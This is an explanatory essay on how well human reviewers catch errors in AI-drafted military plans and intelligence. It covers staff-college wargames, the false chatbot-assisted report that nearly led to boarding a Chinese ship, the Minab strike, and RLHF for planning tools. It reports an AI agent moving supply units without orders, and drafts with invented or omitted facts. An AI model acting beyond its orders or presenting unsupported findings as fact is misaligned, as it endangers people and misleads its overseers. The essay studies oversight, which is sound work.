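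In an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, 61 students played a division's staff for two weeks, and a single medical officer with little targeting experience had to play the corps headquarters above them. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), the officer used an AI system to write the corps's intelligence updates and guidance. Such summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but they averaged 20 with AI.

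The article praises the quality of this material, but one person outside the field could hardly have checked 20 pages as well as specialists could check three. The officer also fed earlier AI summaries back into the system, so an early error could have affected later reports. This mattered less than it would in an operation, because the AI was inventing the events of a fictional war. If it reported a mass migration behind the division's lines, the migration became part of the scenario. A contradiction between two reports would still have been an error, but the article gives no count of those. It warns that relying on AI too much could produce "voluminous but shallow products".

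Another experiment at the college compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents based on models similar to GPT-4.1. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the staff finished their mission analysis in about five hours and the pair in two. The experimenters rated the AI-assisted briefing 60% equivalent to the staff's, or 90% when they excluded slides that depended on maps and diagrams. They preferred the AI's wording of the problem and the mission, but the AI-assisted briefing lacked items such as risk assessments because nobody had told the agents to include them.

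The pair spent one hour setting up the agents and one hour generating the briefing. The article lists no separate time for checking it, so some of the three hours saved may have come from skipping checks. The agent that assembled the briefing worked only from the other agents' summaries, without access to the original orders, so it could not have found a task that the summaries left out. The experimenters found the missing risk assessments because they could compare the briefing with a complete one by 14 people, which a staff that uses AI to save work would not have.

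### Checks in the wargame and at Fort Polk

On 12 November 2025, the college also used an AI agent to work out the result of each turn in a wargame, in which two groups of 16 officers tested plans for a campaign in the Pacific. Participants and instructors describe the game in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two.

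After each turn, the agent wrote 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers then checked the result together for 60 to 90 seconds, although reading it at 250 words a minute would take three to five minutes. Each turn also produced 100 to 200 separate pieces of data. If all 16 officers in a group had divided these up, they would have had about 5 to 14 seconds for each item. They might have read more during the rest of the 15-to-25-minute turn, but the formal check was too short for anyone to compare many figures with their sources.

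The officers still found errors. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated how many missiles would arrive at once, corrected overly optimistic loss estimates, and stopped the agent from moving supply units without orders. They could consult tables of hit probabilities for the missile results, but had no such table for much else. The article doesn't report how many errors they missed.

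On the sixth turn, the agent also reported a serious fuel shortage at a staging base before the group's logistics planners noticed it. The Velm order had the same kind of fault. According to the article, the groups with AI also identified 40% more risks and alternative branches than the others. An AI can therefore be useful for checking people's plans even when people struggle to check the plans it drafts.

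Using AI both to draft a plan and to judge the game that tests it is risky, though. The War College team discovered the resource problem in Donovan's plan by playing it out. If the same model had also judged the game, it might have ignored the resource limits again and rated the plan a success. The staff college students avoided most of this risk because they had developed their own courses of action.

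The Army's most detailed account of errors in drafted orders comes from a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe the rotation for the Modern War Institute. The brigade used AI to help write three complete operations orders, each in about 23 hours. For one of them, the lead plans officer stood at a map and explained the plan aloud for about 20 minutes while colleagues added details. Within another half hour, an AI tool turned the transcript into a first draft in the correct format.

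Across the planning cycle, the captains saw polished drafts with wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. They warn that any of these errors could have caused one unit to miss a rendezvous with another or to fire on it. The section chiefs caught the errors, and the captains credit training and a refusal to trust unchecked output.

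Another likely reason is that the staff already knew the plan, because they had worked it out by hand before the tool wrote anything. They deliberately kept AI from generating courses of action. A chief who had helped to name the control measures would probably notice an invented one. These reviewers had the mental picture that Bainbridge thought operators lose when a machine does the work. They were checking whether a draft matched their own decisions, which is easier than checking whether a machine's plan would work.

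The brigade also used AI to pick out tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and sent its first warning order within an hour. The captains found using AI less error-prone than searching by hand. But the staff had not yet studied the division's order closely, so a missing task would have been harder to notice than an inverted phase line. The account lists only the errors people caught, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it.

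### Trials in emergency planning

Civilian trials offer little more evidence on how well people catch errors in plans. *ChEmREF* (2025) tests how well language models answer questions about chemical emergencies. To check an AI judge, one emergency medical technician certified to deal with hazardous materials reviewed 96 answers using the relevant part of the official response guidebook. The technician largely agreed with the judge, but had an easier task than a responder at the scene, who may not know which page to consult.

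FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* uses generative AI to help communities write hazard mitigation plans, which set out how to reduce damage from future disasters. Local officials usually have months to review such a plan, so even a good review would be little evidence of how well a tired incident team checks an evacuation order at night.

### What newer models still leave out

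The Army and Marine exercises used GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, both now out of date. Current models are much better at arithmetic and at keeping track of information in long documents. A staff that repeated the May 2025 wargame would probably find far fewer wrong movement times. But if most of the remaining errors are omissions, better arithmetic would not make them easier for a reviewer to find.

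In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on mission analysis. They gave the models ten to twelve documents on each of ten invented crises and asked for a briefing of up to 3,000 words on each crisis. Planning experts had written a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail items for the ten crises, covering points a briefing should include and mistakes it should avoid, and an AI judge used these items to grade the briefings.

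The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Briefings from the main group of models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed several facts, and 33% of those that the models had to infer. The models were good at listing the limits on an operation and worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know.

About 60% of the missing points were plain omissions, and in under 2% the briefing said something incorrect or unsupported instead. Another 28% could not be classified. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase is true, so a reviewer who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong, but the staff will not know whom to call. Each briefing also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical. A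 common mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact, which a reviewer can catch by checking the source.

Newer models do better. On a scale where a perfect briefing scores 1, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4, and it made the fewest listed mistakes of any model. Its score rose by another 0.078 without the word limit, so the limit caused some of its omissions, though a longer briefing also takes longer to check.

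Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, although their results do not help to sell its planning software. They did not collect human-written briefings for comparison, and human staffs might leave out just as much. A paper on Scale AI's website calls current experiments with AI in wargames "fragmented, weakly instrumented" and says they produce too little comparative evidence.

Experts often disagree about what counts as an error, so better instruments would not settle every question. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four trained planners to grade the same 190 items from the AI's briefings. Even with written criteria for each item, the planners split two against two on 26 items. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts could therefore calculate quite different detection rates from the same reviewed plan.

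## Reports from operations

The clearest public case of AI-written text getting past military reviewers comes from the war between the United States and Iran. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and an analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Other outlets soon repeated the story, but they relied on CNN and so don't corroborate it.

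### From a chatbot to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence, and the report circulated in the military.

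Commanders acted on the report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's breakdown of what its four sources said. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, when they discovered the use of AI and the mistake about the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

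One source called the report "entirely false", which fits what the officials found. The same source said it "almost started a war", but that is one person's guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding that never happened.

Nobody who handled the report, including the analyst, caught the error until the aircraft had taken off. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A reader who sees the claim about the cargo in a raw chatbot answer may wonder where it came from, but may assume that someone has already checked its source if it appears in a properly formatted report. Using AI for the formatting, which sounds harmless, may therefore have made the original error harder to catch.

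The error in the interception plan was in the intelligence it started from, which planners often have to take as given. The staff could have checked their own work perfectly, including the size of the team and the fuel for the aircraft, and still sent a boarding party to the wrong ship.

### What remains unknown about the ship

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's story doesn't explain how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how the error came to light. The query about the manifest partly explains how the analyst used AI, but CNN doesn't report what the analyst typed, what the chatbot answered or whether it cited any evidence.

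The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, though the chatbot could instead have drawn a bad inference from genuine intercepts. A reviewer can catch an invented cargo by checking the manifest, but has to understand the intercepts to catch a bad inference. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which error occurred.

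The chatbot is also unidentified. It had access to secret intelligence, so it was probably not GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon was still planning to extend to secret networks in September. Without knowing the model, nobody can say whether a newer one would have avoided the mistake.

It is also unclear who reviewed the report between the analyst and the commanders. Several people may have read it and found nothing wrong, which would be evidence that human review is weak, or the command may have skipped the review. Both are possible because CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

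Knowing what prompted the last-minute check would be especially useful. If officials always re-examine the evidence before an armed operation against a major power, they would probably catch the next such error, though perhaps not one in a routine supply plan. If someone simply happened to have doubts about the ship, the next error might get through. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions either.

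Keating thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has reported what other evidence the analyst had. The term would fit well if the analyst ignored a manifest that contradicted the chatbot. If the analyst had only the chatbot's answer and no time to look further, the mistake was a different one, and better training about bias might not have prevented it.

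### The school in Minab

On the first day of the same war, in late February 2026, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children to around 175 people in all. US investigators thought American forces were likely responsible. This case concerns target data and may not involve any text drafted by a language model.

The most detailed explanation comes from the *Los Angeles Times*, as reported in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. The database's main component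 dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

The fault resembles the missing bridge warning in the Velm order. Someone in the organisation had the necessary information, but the people who approved the plan did not have it in front of them. They could have read the target's entry carefully and found nothing wrong.

The role of Palantir's Maven Smart System is less clear. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. Air Force Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates. Neither figure shows that Maven or Claude suggested the school. Because the target database already listed the building as military, a planner working without AI could also have chosen it.

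Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools helped pick targets but that humans approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. But a person can approve a target without verifying it, and Air Force Times reported that officials had still not said whether anyone had checked this target's accuracy. US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

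*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed humans rather than AI. The outdated entry supports their account. AI could still have contributed by increasing the number of targets that people had to check. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about one every 86 seconds.

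The pace of the strikes doesn't show how much time there was for checking, which could have started much earlier. If comparing one site with recent imagery takes half an hour, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 60 analysts. The half-hour is an assumption, but it suggests that the number of trained people mattered at least as much as the speed of the software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had withered as a career and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

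Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven with changes meant to make it re-review the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. How much this helps depends on which sources the system can access. If it rereads the same outdated entry, it will probably reach the same conclusion, and the 2019 note will stay unread in a separate tool. Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would alert a person to any discrepancy. That could catch more errors of this kind, because a public map doesn't copy its labels from a military database. It wouldn't help with a building that the map also mislabels or leaves unlabeled.

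### Lavender and the allegation of rubber-stamping

An earlier dispute, over Israel's war in Gaza, also concerned people who approved targets chosen by a machine. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported on Lavender, a system for identifying members of Hamas as targets. According to Keating's summary, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Lavender did not generate text, so this is not evidence of how well people check AI-drafted plans.

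The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the *Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, because busy analysts may not carry out the independent examination that the rule requires. A reviewer who approves every target catches no errors, so if the allegation is right, a system that is wrong 10% of the time would still produce ten wrong targets in every 100 after review. Neither account includes the number of wrong targets that analysts rejected.

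### Whether people can verify targets fast enough

On 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published the ship story, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reports the hearing in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. It was apparently the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives, describes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and an institute for technology governance, and none represented the Pentagon.

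The witnesses' concern follows from how long checking takes. A commander can approve a list of targets in a minute, but authenticating it means confirming that each building still matches its description. If software lengthens the list and the staff stays the same size, each target gets less attention. Speed seems to be only part of the problem, because people had years to correct the Minab entry. More time helps only if someone uses it to consult a source that could reveal the error.

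The Pentagon doesn't appear to have answered the witnesses directly. Its general position is that the military needs to adopt AI quickly and that people remain responsible. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and mentioned targeting among the uses of AI. The department's principles also call for AI to be traceable and reliable and for personnel to exercise appropriate judgement over it. In the ship case, the report was evidently not traceable enough for its readers to realise that a chatbot had supplied the main finding.

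The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that only drafts plans would then fall under a policy written for weapons. The effect on errors would depend on whether the revised directive required people to check the evidence or only to sign off. Lawmakers may also lack basic facts about current practice. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

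### Intelligence failures before AI

Both American cases have close precedents from before generative AI. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply agency. The databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address.

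These precedents make it hard to blame AI entirely for either case. The Minab error in particular could have happened in 1999. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, made a similar point to Keating: "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers did not ask where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was. The AI-assisted error about the ship was also caught before anyone boarded, while the government stood by its claim about the *Yinhe* until the cargo had been searched.

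Schneider nevertheless thinks AI makes the old problem worse, because officers can more easily feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. The ship case supports this. To write such a report by hand, the analyst would have had to find the intercepts, connect them with the manifest and write out the argument, and might have noticed at any of these steps that the evidence was thin. The analyst could also have explained the conclusion to colleagues who asked about it.

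But human analysts can also fool themselves while doing that work, as the *Yinhe* affair showed. To find out whether AI has made false reports more common, researchers would need to compare the number analysts wrote before they had chatbots with the number they write now, but neither figure is public.

### Why cases cannot give a detection rate

A detection rate can't be calculated from public cases, because they leave out most errors. Journalists don't hear about a wrong cargo that an analyst spots in a chatbot's answer and deletes, or about an error that nobody notices. The ship case became news because the error went unnoticed long enough for aircraft to take off, someone then found it, and four people were willing to talk about a secret operation.

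The public can see the same number of errors whether reviewers detect 99% of them or 10%. Suppose that a military's AI tools make 1,000 serious errors in a year, and officials find one so late that it reaches the press. If reviewers quietly catch 990 of the others and nobody ever notices the remaining nine, the detection rate is about 99%. If reviewers quietly catch 99 and nobody notices the remaining 900, the rate is 10%.

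The real number of errors could easily be in this range. According to Graham, more than two million people used GenAI.mil in one week. If only one in 1,000 of them used it to draft part of a plan or an intelligence report, and 1% of those drafts contained a serious error, that would be 20 serious errors a week, or about 1,000 a year. Both rates are guesses, and the total excludes every other AI system the military uses.

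CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before the one about the ship. That is reason to doubt it was a fluke, but the public accounts don't give the number or severity of the earlier errors, or identify who caught them.

Some errors are also much more likely than others to become public. A strike on a school leaves a ruined building and grieving families, so people investigate. If a model misreads a report and the resulting order sends a patrol to watch an empty road, the patrol sees nothing, and its officers may conclude that the enemy changed plans. Errors of omission are probably the least visible. When a plan fails because it had no alternative route, investigators may blame the weather or the enemy and never check what the draft left out.

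## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and how it is proposed for planning tools

If reviewers miss many errors, one remedy is to give them drafts with fewer errors. Several analysts and companies want to do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using planners' ratings and corrections to train the model that drafts for them. The ratings depend on the same human judgement as the review, so a rater who misses an error may teach the model to repeat it.

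### How ratings change a model

Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 requests, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers without any human ratings, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

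*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves money because people need to judge only a sample of the answers, and that raters compare answers instead of scoring them because people score inconsistently. Two planners who would choose the same plan may score it seven and five out of ten.

Suppose a model has written two drafts of the Velm evacuation order. Draft *a* sends the trucks to the southern district first, so the hospital's patients leave before the power fails. Draft *b* starts in the north. A planner compares them and chooses *a*.

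The reward model takes the request and a draft and computes a score, *r*, for how much a rater would like that draft. The difference between two scores gives a probability:

P(planner prefers *a* to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as *a*'s lead grows. Bradley and Terry published this way of modelling comparisons in 1952.

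Before training, the reward model might give *a* a score of 0.2 and *b* a score of 0.5, which means a 43% chance that the planner prefers *a*. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), a penalty that is large when the model gave the planner's choice a low probability. After training on this pair and thousands of others, the scores might be 1.0 and −0.1, which raises the probability to 75% and lowers the penalty from 0.85 to 0.29. Training would also move the scores to about 1.1 apart if three in four planners preferred *a*.

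Developers then train the drafting model itself. It writes a draft, the reward model scores it, and the training software makes the model more likely to write drafts that score well. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over the drafts *y* that the model writes:

*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training writes draft *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that it would have written *y* before this step. The logarithm is therefore large for a draft that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The developers choose β, which sets how heavily departing from the starting model counts against the reward.

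To see what β does, suppose the model can write only drafts *a* and *b*, and writes *a* 20% of the time before training. The training target is then highest when the odds of *a* against *b* are e^(1.1/β) times their starting value.

| β | Chance that the model writes the hospital-first draft |
|---|---|
| Before this step | 20% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

A small β makes *a*, which the planner wanted, more likely. But if the penalty is too small, the model can drift towards strange drafts that the reward model happens to score highly, because the reward model only estimates what raters like and is least reliable for text unlike anything they have rated.

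The planner's choice also doesn't include a reason. The planner may have preferred draft *a* because it put the hospital first, because it was shorter, or because its paragraphs were in the usual order. The reward model can separate these explanations only by training on many varied pairs. If both drafts described plans that would run out of fuel after the second lift, this comparison would contain no information about fuel.

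### What this training is good at

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, where everything in the answer should come from the source, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. That improvement came from the whole procedure, including the contractors' written examples. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. A planning tool would similarly be fitted to the preferences of whichever officers rated its drafts.

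*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. Developers now combine it with other methods, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer instead of a rater. A program could check the driving time in the Velm order, and also the fuel if it had the stock report. Nobody can write a similar program to check whether the enemy will defend the northern bank, so developers would have to rely on ratings for the parts of a plan that are hardest to judge.

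*InstructionCP* (2024) describes two newer methods. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output, which would suit a busy staff because planners already accept or reject drafts as part of their work. But a rejection gives even less information than a comparison about what was wrong with a draft.

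### Who wants to use it for planning

Under the operational proposal, planners would rate or correct drafts as they worked, and the tool would gradually learn doctrine, the staff's format and the commander's priorities. A correction can serve as a comparison, since the planner evidently preferred the edited draft to the original. If the planner moves the southern district to the top of the loading order and signs the result, that edit becomes a training example with no extra work for the staff.

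Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the article on Hermes with Tadross, wants to start in military schools. In *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, published by CSIS, the think tank where he works, he proposes that the Army record students' courses of action, their reasons, and their criticisms and corrections, and turn these into preference data. The Army would use only work that instructors rated in the top half. Its leaders would order all schools to collect the data, and its Training and Doctrine Command would label the data, check its accuracy and set benchmarks. Officers could earn credentials for good feedback, such as validating an AI-generated staff estimate or finding a situation the machine had missed. Jensen promises planning tools that learn from the Army's "most gifted leaders" and anticipate a commander's intent.

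Schools have two advantages for this. Several groups often plan for the same scenario, so an instructor who ranks ten groups' plans produces 45 comparisons. Students also have more time than a staff at war. However, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons of their own models' answers, and recommended repeating this as the model changed. Rankings of student plans would show what officers admire in each other's work, but might include few of the errors a model typically makes. Students would therefore need to judge the model's drafts as well.

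Jensen is less consistent about the cost. The CSIS article says the idea is "not cost-neutral" because the Army would have to pay for computers, secure systems for labelling data, and technical staff. But *Building a New Brain* (Jensen, 2025) says the change "isn't hard or costly" and suggests paying for the data collection with savings on administrators and faculty.

Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager, proposes something similar for intelligence analysts in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*. Developers would first train a model on unclassified military material, then on classified documents in a system cut off from the internet. Analysts with security clearances would then correct its answers and rank them, "squashing errors before they become problems". This is the strongest claim made for the method in these proposals, and Stackpole gives no measurements to support it. He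 also wants the model to find and cite documents for every answer, which may improve accuracy more than the rankings would.

Scale AI has sold this idea the longest. Its announcement of the Donovan platform, reprinted by Intelligence Community News as *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*, said that Donovan used RLHF to "continuously fine-tune the technology" for the mission. On its current *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* page, the company promises knowledge of the defence field, a writing style that follows the intelligence community's guidelines, and "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses".

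The company's best-documented use of RLHF was more modest. In 2024 it adapted Meta's Llama 3 into a model named Defense Llama, using supervised fine-tuning (training on examples to imitate) to teach it doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and RLHF to adjust its tone. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Tadross said his team had built many of the preferred responses from the intelligence community's existing style guides. He said an informal, social-media tone "doesn't instill a lot of confidence". Reviewers can read and compare drafts more easily when they are in the right format, but in the case of the Chinese ship, the familiar format may have helped a false claim pass as finished intelligence.

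*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues for smaller staffs that rely on AI. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such tools, and the Pentagon's AI office paid for the report. Its recommendations may still be right, but much of the case for them comes from people who want the Pentagon to buy AI tools.

A planning tool is supposed to learn format, doctrine and the commander's priorities, which also differ in how well they suit this training. A format is stable, and a rater can quickly see whether a draft follows it. Doctrine changes slowly, but knowing it doesn't guarantee a good plan. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on manuals and other military documents to write courses of action for a battalion. The model did well on some scenarios but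 gave inconsistent outputs. A commander's priorities can change overnight, and training them into a model could leave the next commander with a tool that still reflects the previous commander's priorities.

### Feedback in the prompt

A planner can also correct a model by typing what should change. The software adds the comment to the prompt, and the model uses it to write the next draft. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so the comment won't affect a new conversation unless someone saves it and includes it again. RLHF does change the weights, so its effects last and reach every user of that model.

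COA-GPT, the experimental system in Gallitelli's case study, takes feedback through its prompt. Goecks and Waytowich (*COA-GPT*, 2024) built it at the Army Research Laboratory on two versions of GPT-4, one of which could also read a map image. The prompt contains the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit and short extracts from doctrine. The system produces a course of action within seconds, with an order for each friendly unit. The user can then comment in ordinary language and get a revised plan.

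Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II they had adapted to a military scenario, Operation TigerClaw. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The enemy mostly waited in fixed positions. The score rose by ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each friendly unit that was lost or retreated across a bridge.

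COA-GPT received the same comments on every plan that got feedback. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split the other ground forces into two groups, each attacking one of the enemy's artillery units. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each one ten times.

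They compared the results with those of a human expert, who played 15 times, and two earlier reinforcement-learning methods, each tested with two kinds of input. Without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the earlier AI methods, one of which took 112,000 simulated battles to train. The version that also used a map image only equalled them. Average scores rose and varied less with successive rounds of feedback, and the map version overtook the earlier methods after one round and stayed ahead after two. The best version scored 3.4% below the human expert.

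COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the other methods and the human could give new orders throughout the battle. In the score, destroying an enemy unit exactly offset losing a friendly one, which a commander might not accept. Gallitelli warns against relying too much on numerical measures of this kind.

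The 50 simulations per version are weaker evidence than they sound, because the game is mostly deterministic and they tested only five plans. More importantly, the researchers chose the comments in advance, so the improvement shows that a model can carry out a useful correction, but not that a planner reading the draft would have thought of it, which is the harder part of review.

Jensen regards better questions and rules for the model as the basics, and argues that modern warfare also requires RLHF. COA-GPT's results suggest that the basics can be quite effective, at least in a simple scenario against a passive enemy. Temporary instructions such as "hospital first" are better put in the prompt, where they work immediately and another reviewer can read and delete them. But someone has to remember to include them. The planner who requested the Velm order knew about the hospital but left it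 out of the request.

### The Army's plan for learning from many people

Goecks and Waytowich also helped write *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a broader research plan for systems that keep learning from the people who use them. Planners could give instructions, demonstrate what they want, correct an action before the system takes it, or rate and compare results. In the Velm case, a planner might tell the system to move patients first, write a model order, change the third lift, or choose between two drafts. RLHF mainly uses ratings and comparisons, and combining all four kinds of feedback in one system is still an open problem.

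Under the plan, researchers would develop ways for people to guide planning in complex situations, find out how to divide roles and build justified trust within teams of people and machines, and then extend the results to many kinds of battlefield. One suggested role is a "human deception checker", who would look for false information before the system used it. Madison and colleagues also hope such systems will retain a staff's expertise when its members move to new posts.

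Their discussion of disagreement is especially relevant to reviewing plans. Most methods learn from a single person or treat several people's feedback as if it came from one. Suppose nine of ten planners prefer a short evacuation order, while the tenth, an engineer, prefers a longer one because it includes a second route in case the bridge closes. A reward model trained on their pooled choices will learn to score the short order about 2.2 points higher, since the logistic function σ(2.2) is about 0.9. The engineer's knowledge has little effect on the scores, although it may be the only reason anyone had to choose the longer order.

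Madison and colleagues suggest giving some people's feedback more weight, depending on their expertise or the quality of their input. The system would then have to give the engineer's feedback the most weight on bridges but perhaps not on hospitals. The researchers say more work is needed on how to handle conflicting feedback and how to pass on critical information that only a few people have. Headquarters may also lose contact with each other in war, which would interrupt the feedback. The paper is a research agenda, and none of these ideas are tested in it.

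The Army has since continued to develop COA-GPT. In July 2026 it took the system to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin in California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels could direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map. Drawing a route is often easier for a planner than describing it. The researchers also want to study how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs and which skills planners will need most. The article gives no results from the experiment.

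According to the article, soldiers' feedback will refine COA-GPT, which seems to mean that developers will hear the comments and improve the software. An earlier Pentagon exercise, GIDE 9, worked the same way. Breaking Defense reported that feedback from GIDE 9 would lead to software updates and simpler staff procedures, which the next exercise would test. Such feedback can fix problems that ratings can't, such as a missing map or calculator. It differs from both RLHF and a comment in a prompt, although "learning from user feedback" could describe all three.

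### Finding raters and recording their reasons

Expert raters are scarce. In the GDPval figures that Lijo used, an expert took 109 minutes to review one professional draft. If planners needed that long for each of two drafts, 33,000 comparisons would take about 120,000 hours, the work of 60 people for a year. If 1,000 students at military schools shared the work, each would spend about three working weeks on it. Adapting an existing model to one kind of order would probably need far fewer comparisons, and many of them would be quick. But planners who hurry are likely to compare what is easiest to see, such as the format, and skip checking the fuel calculation.

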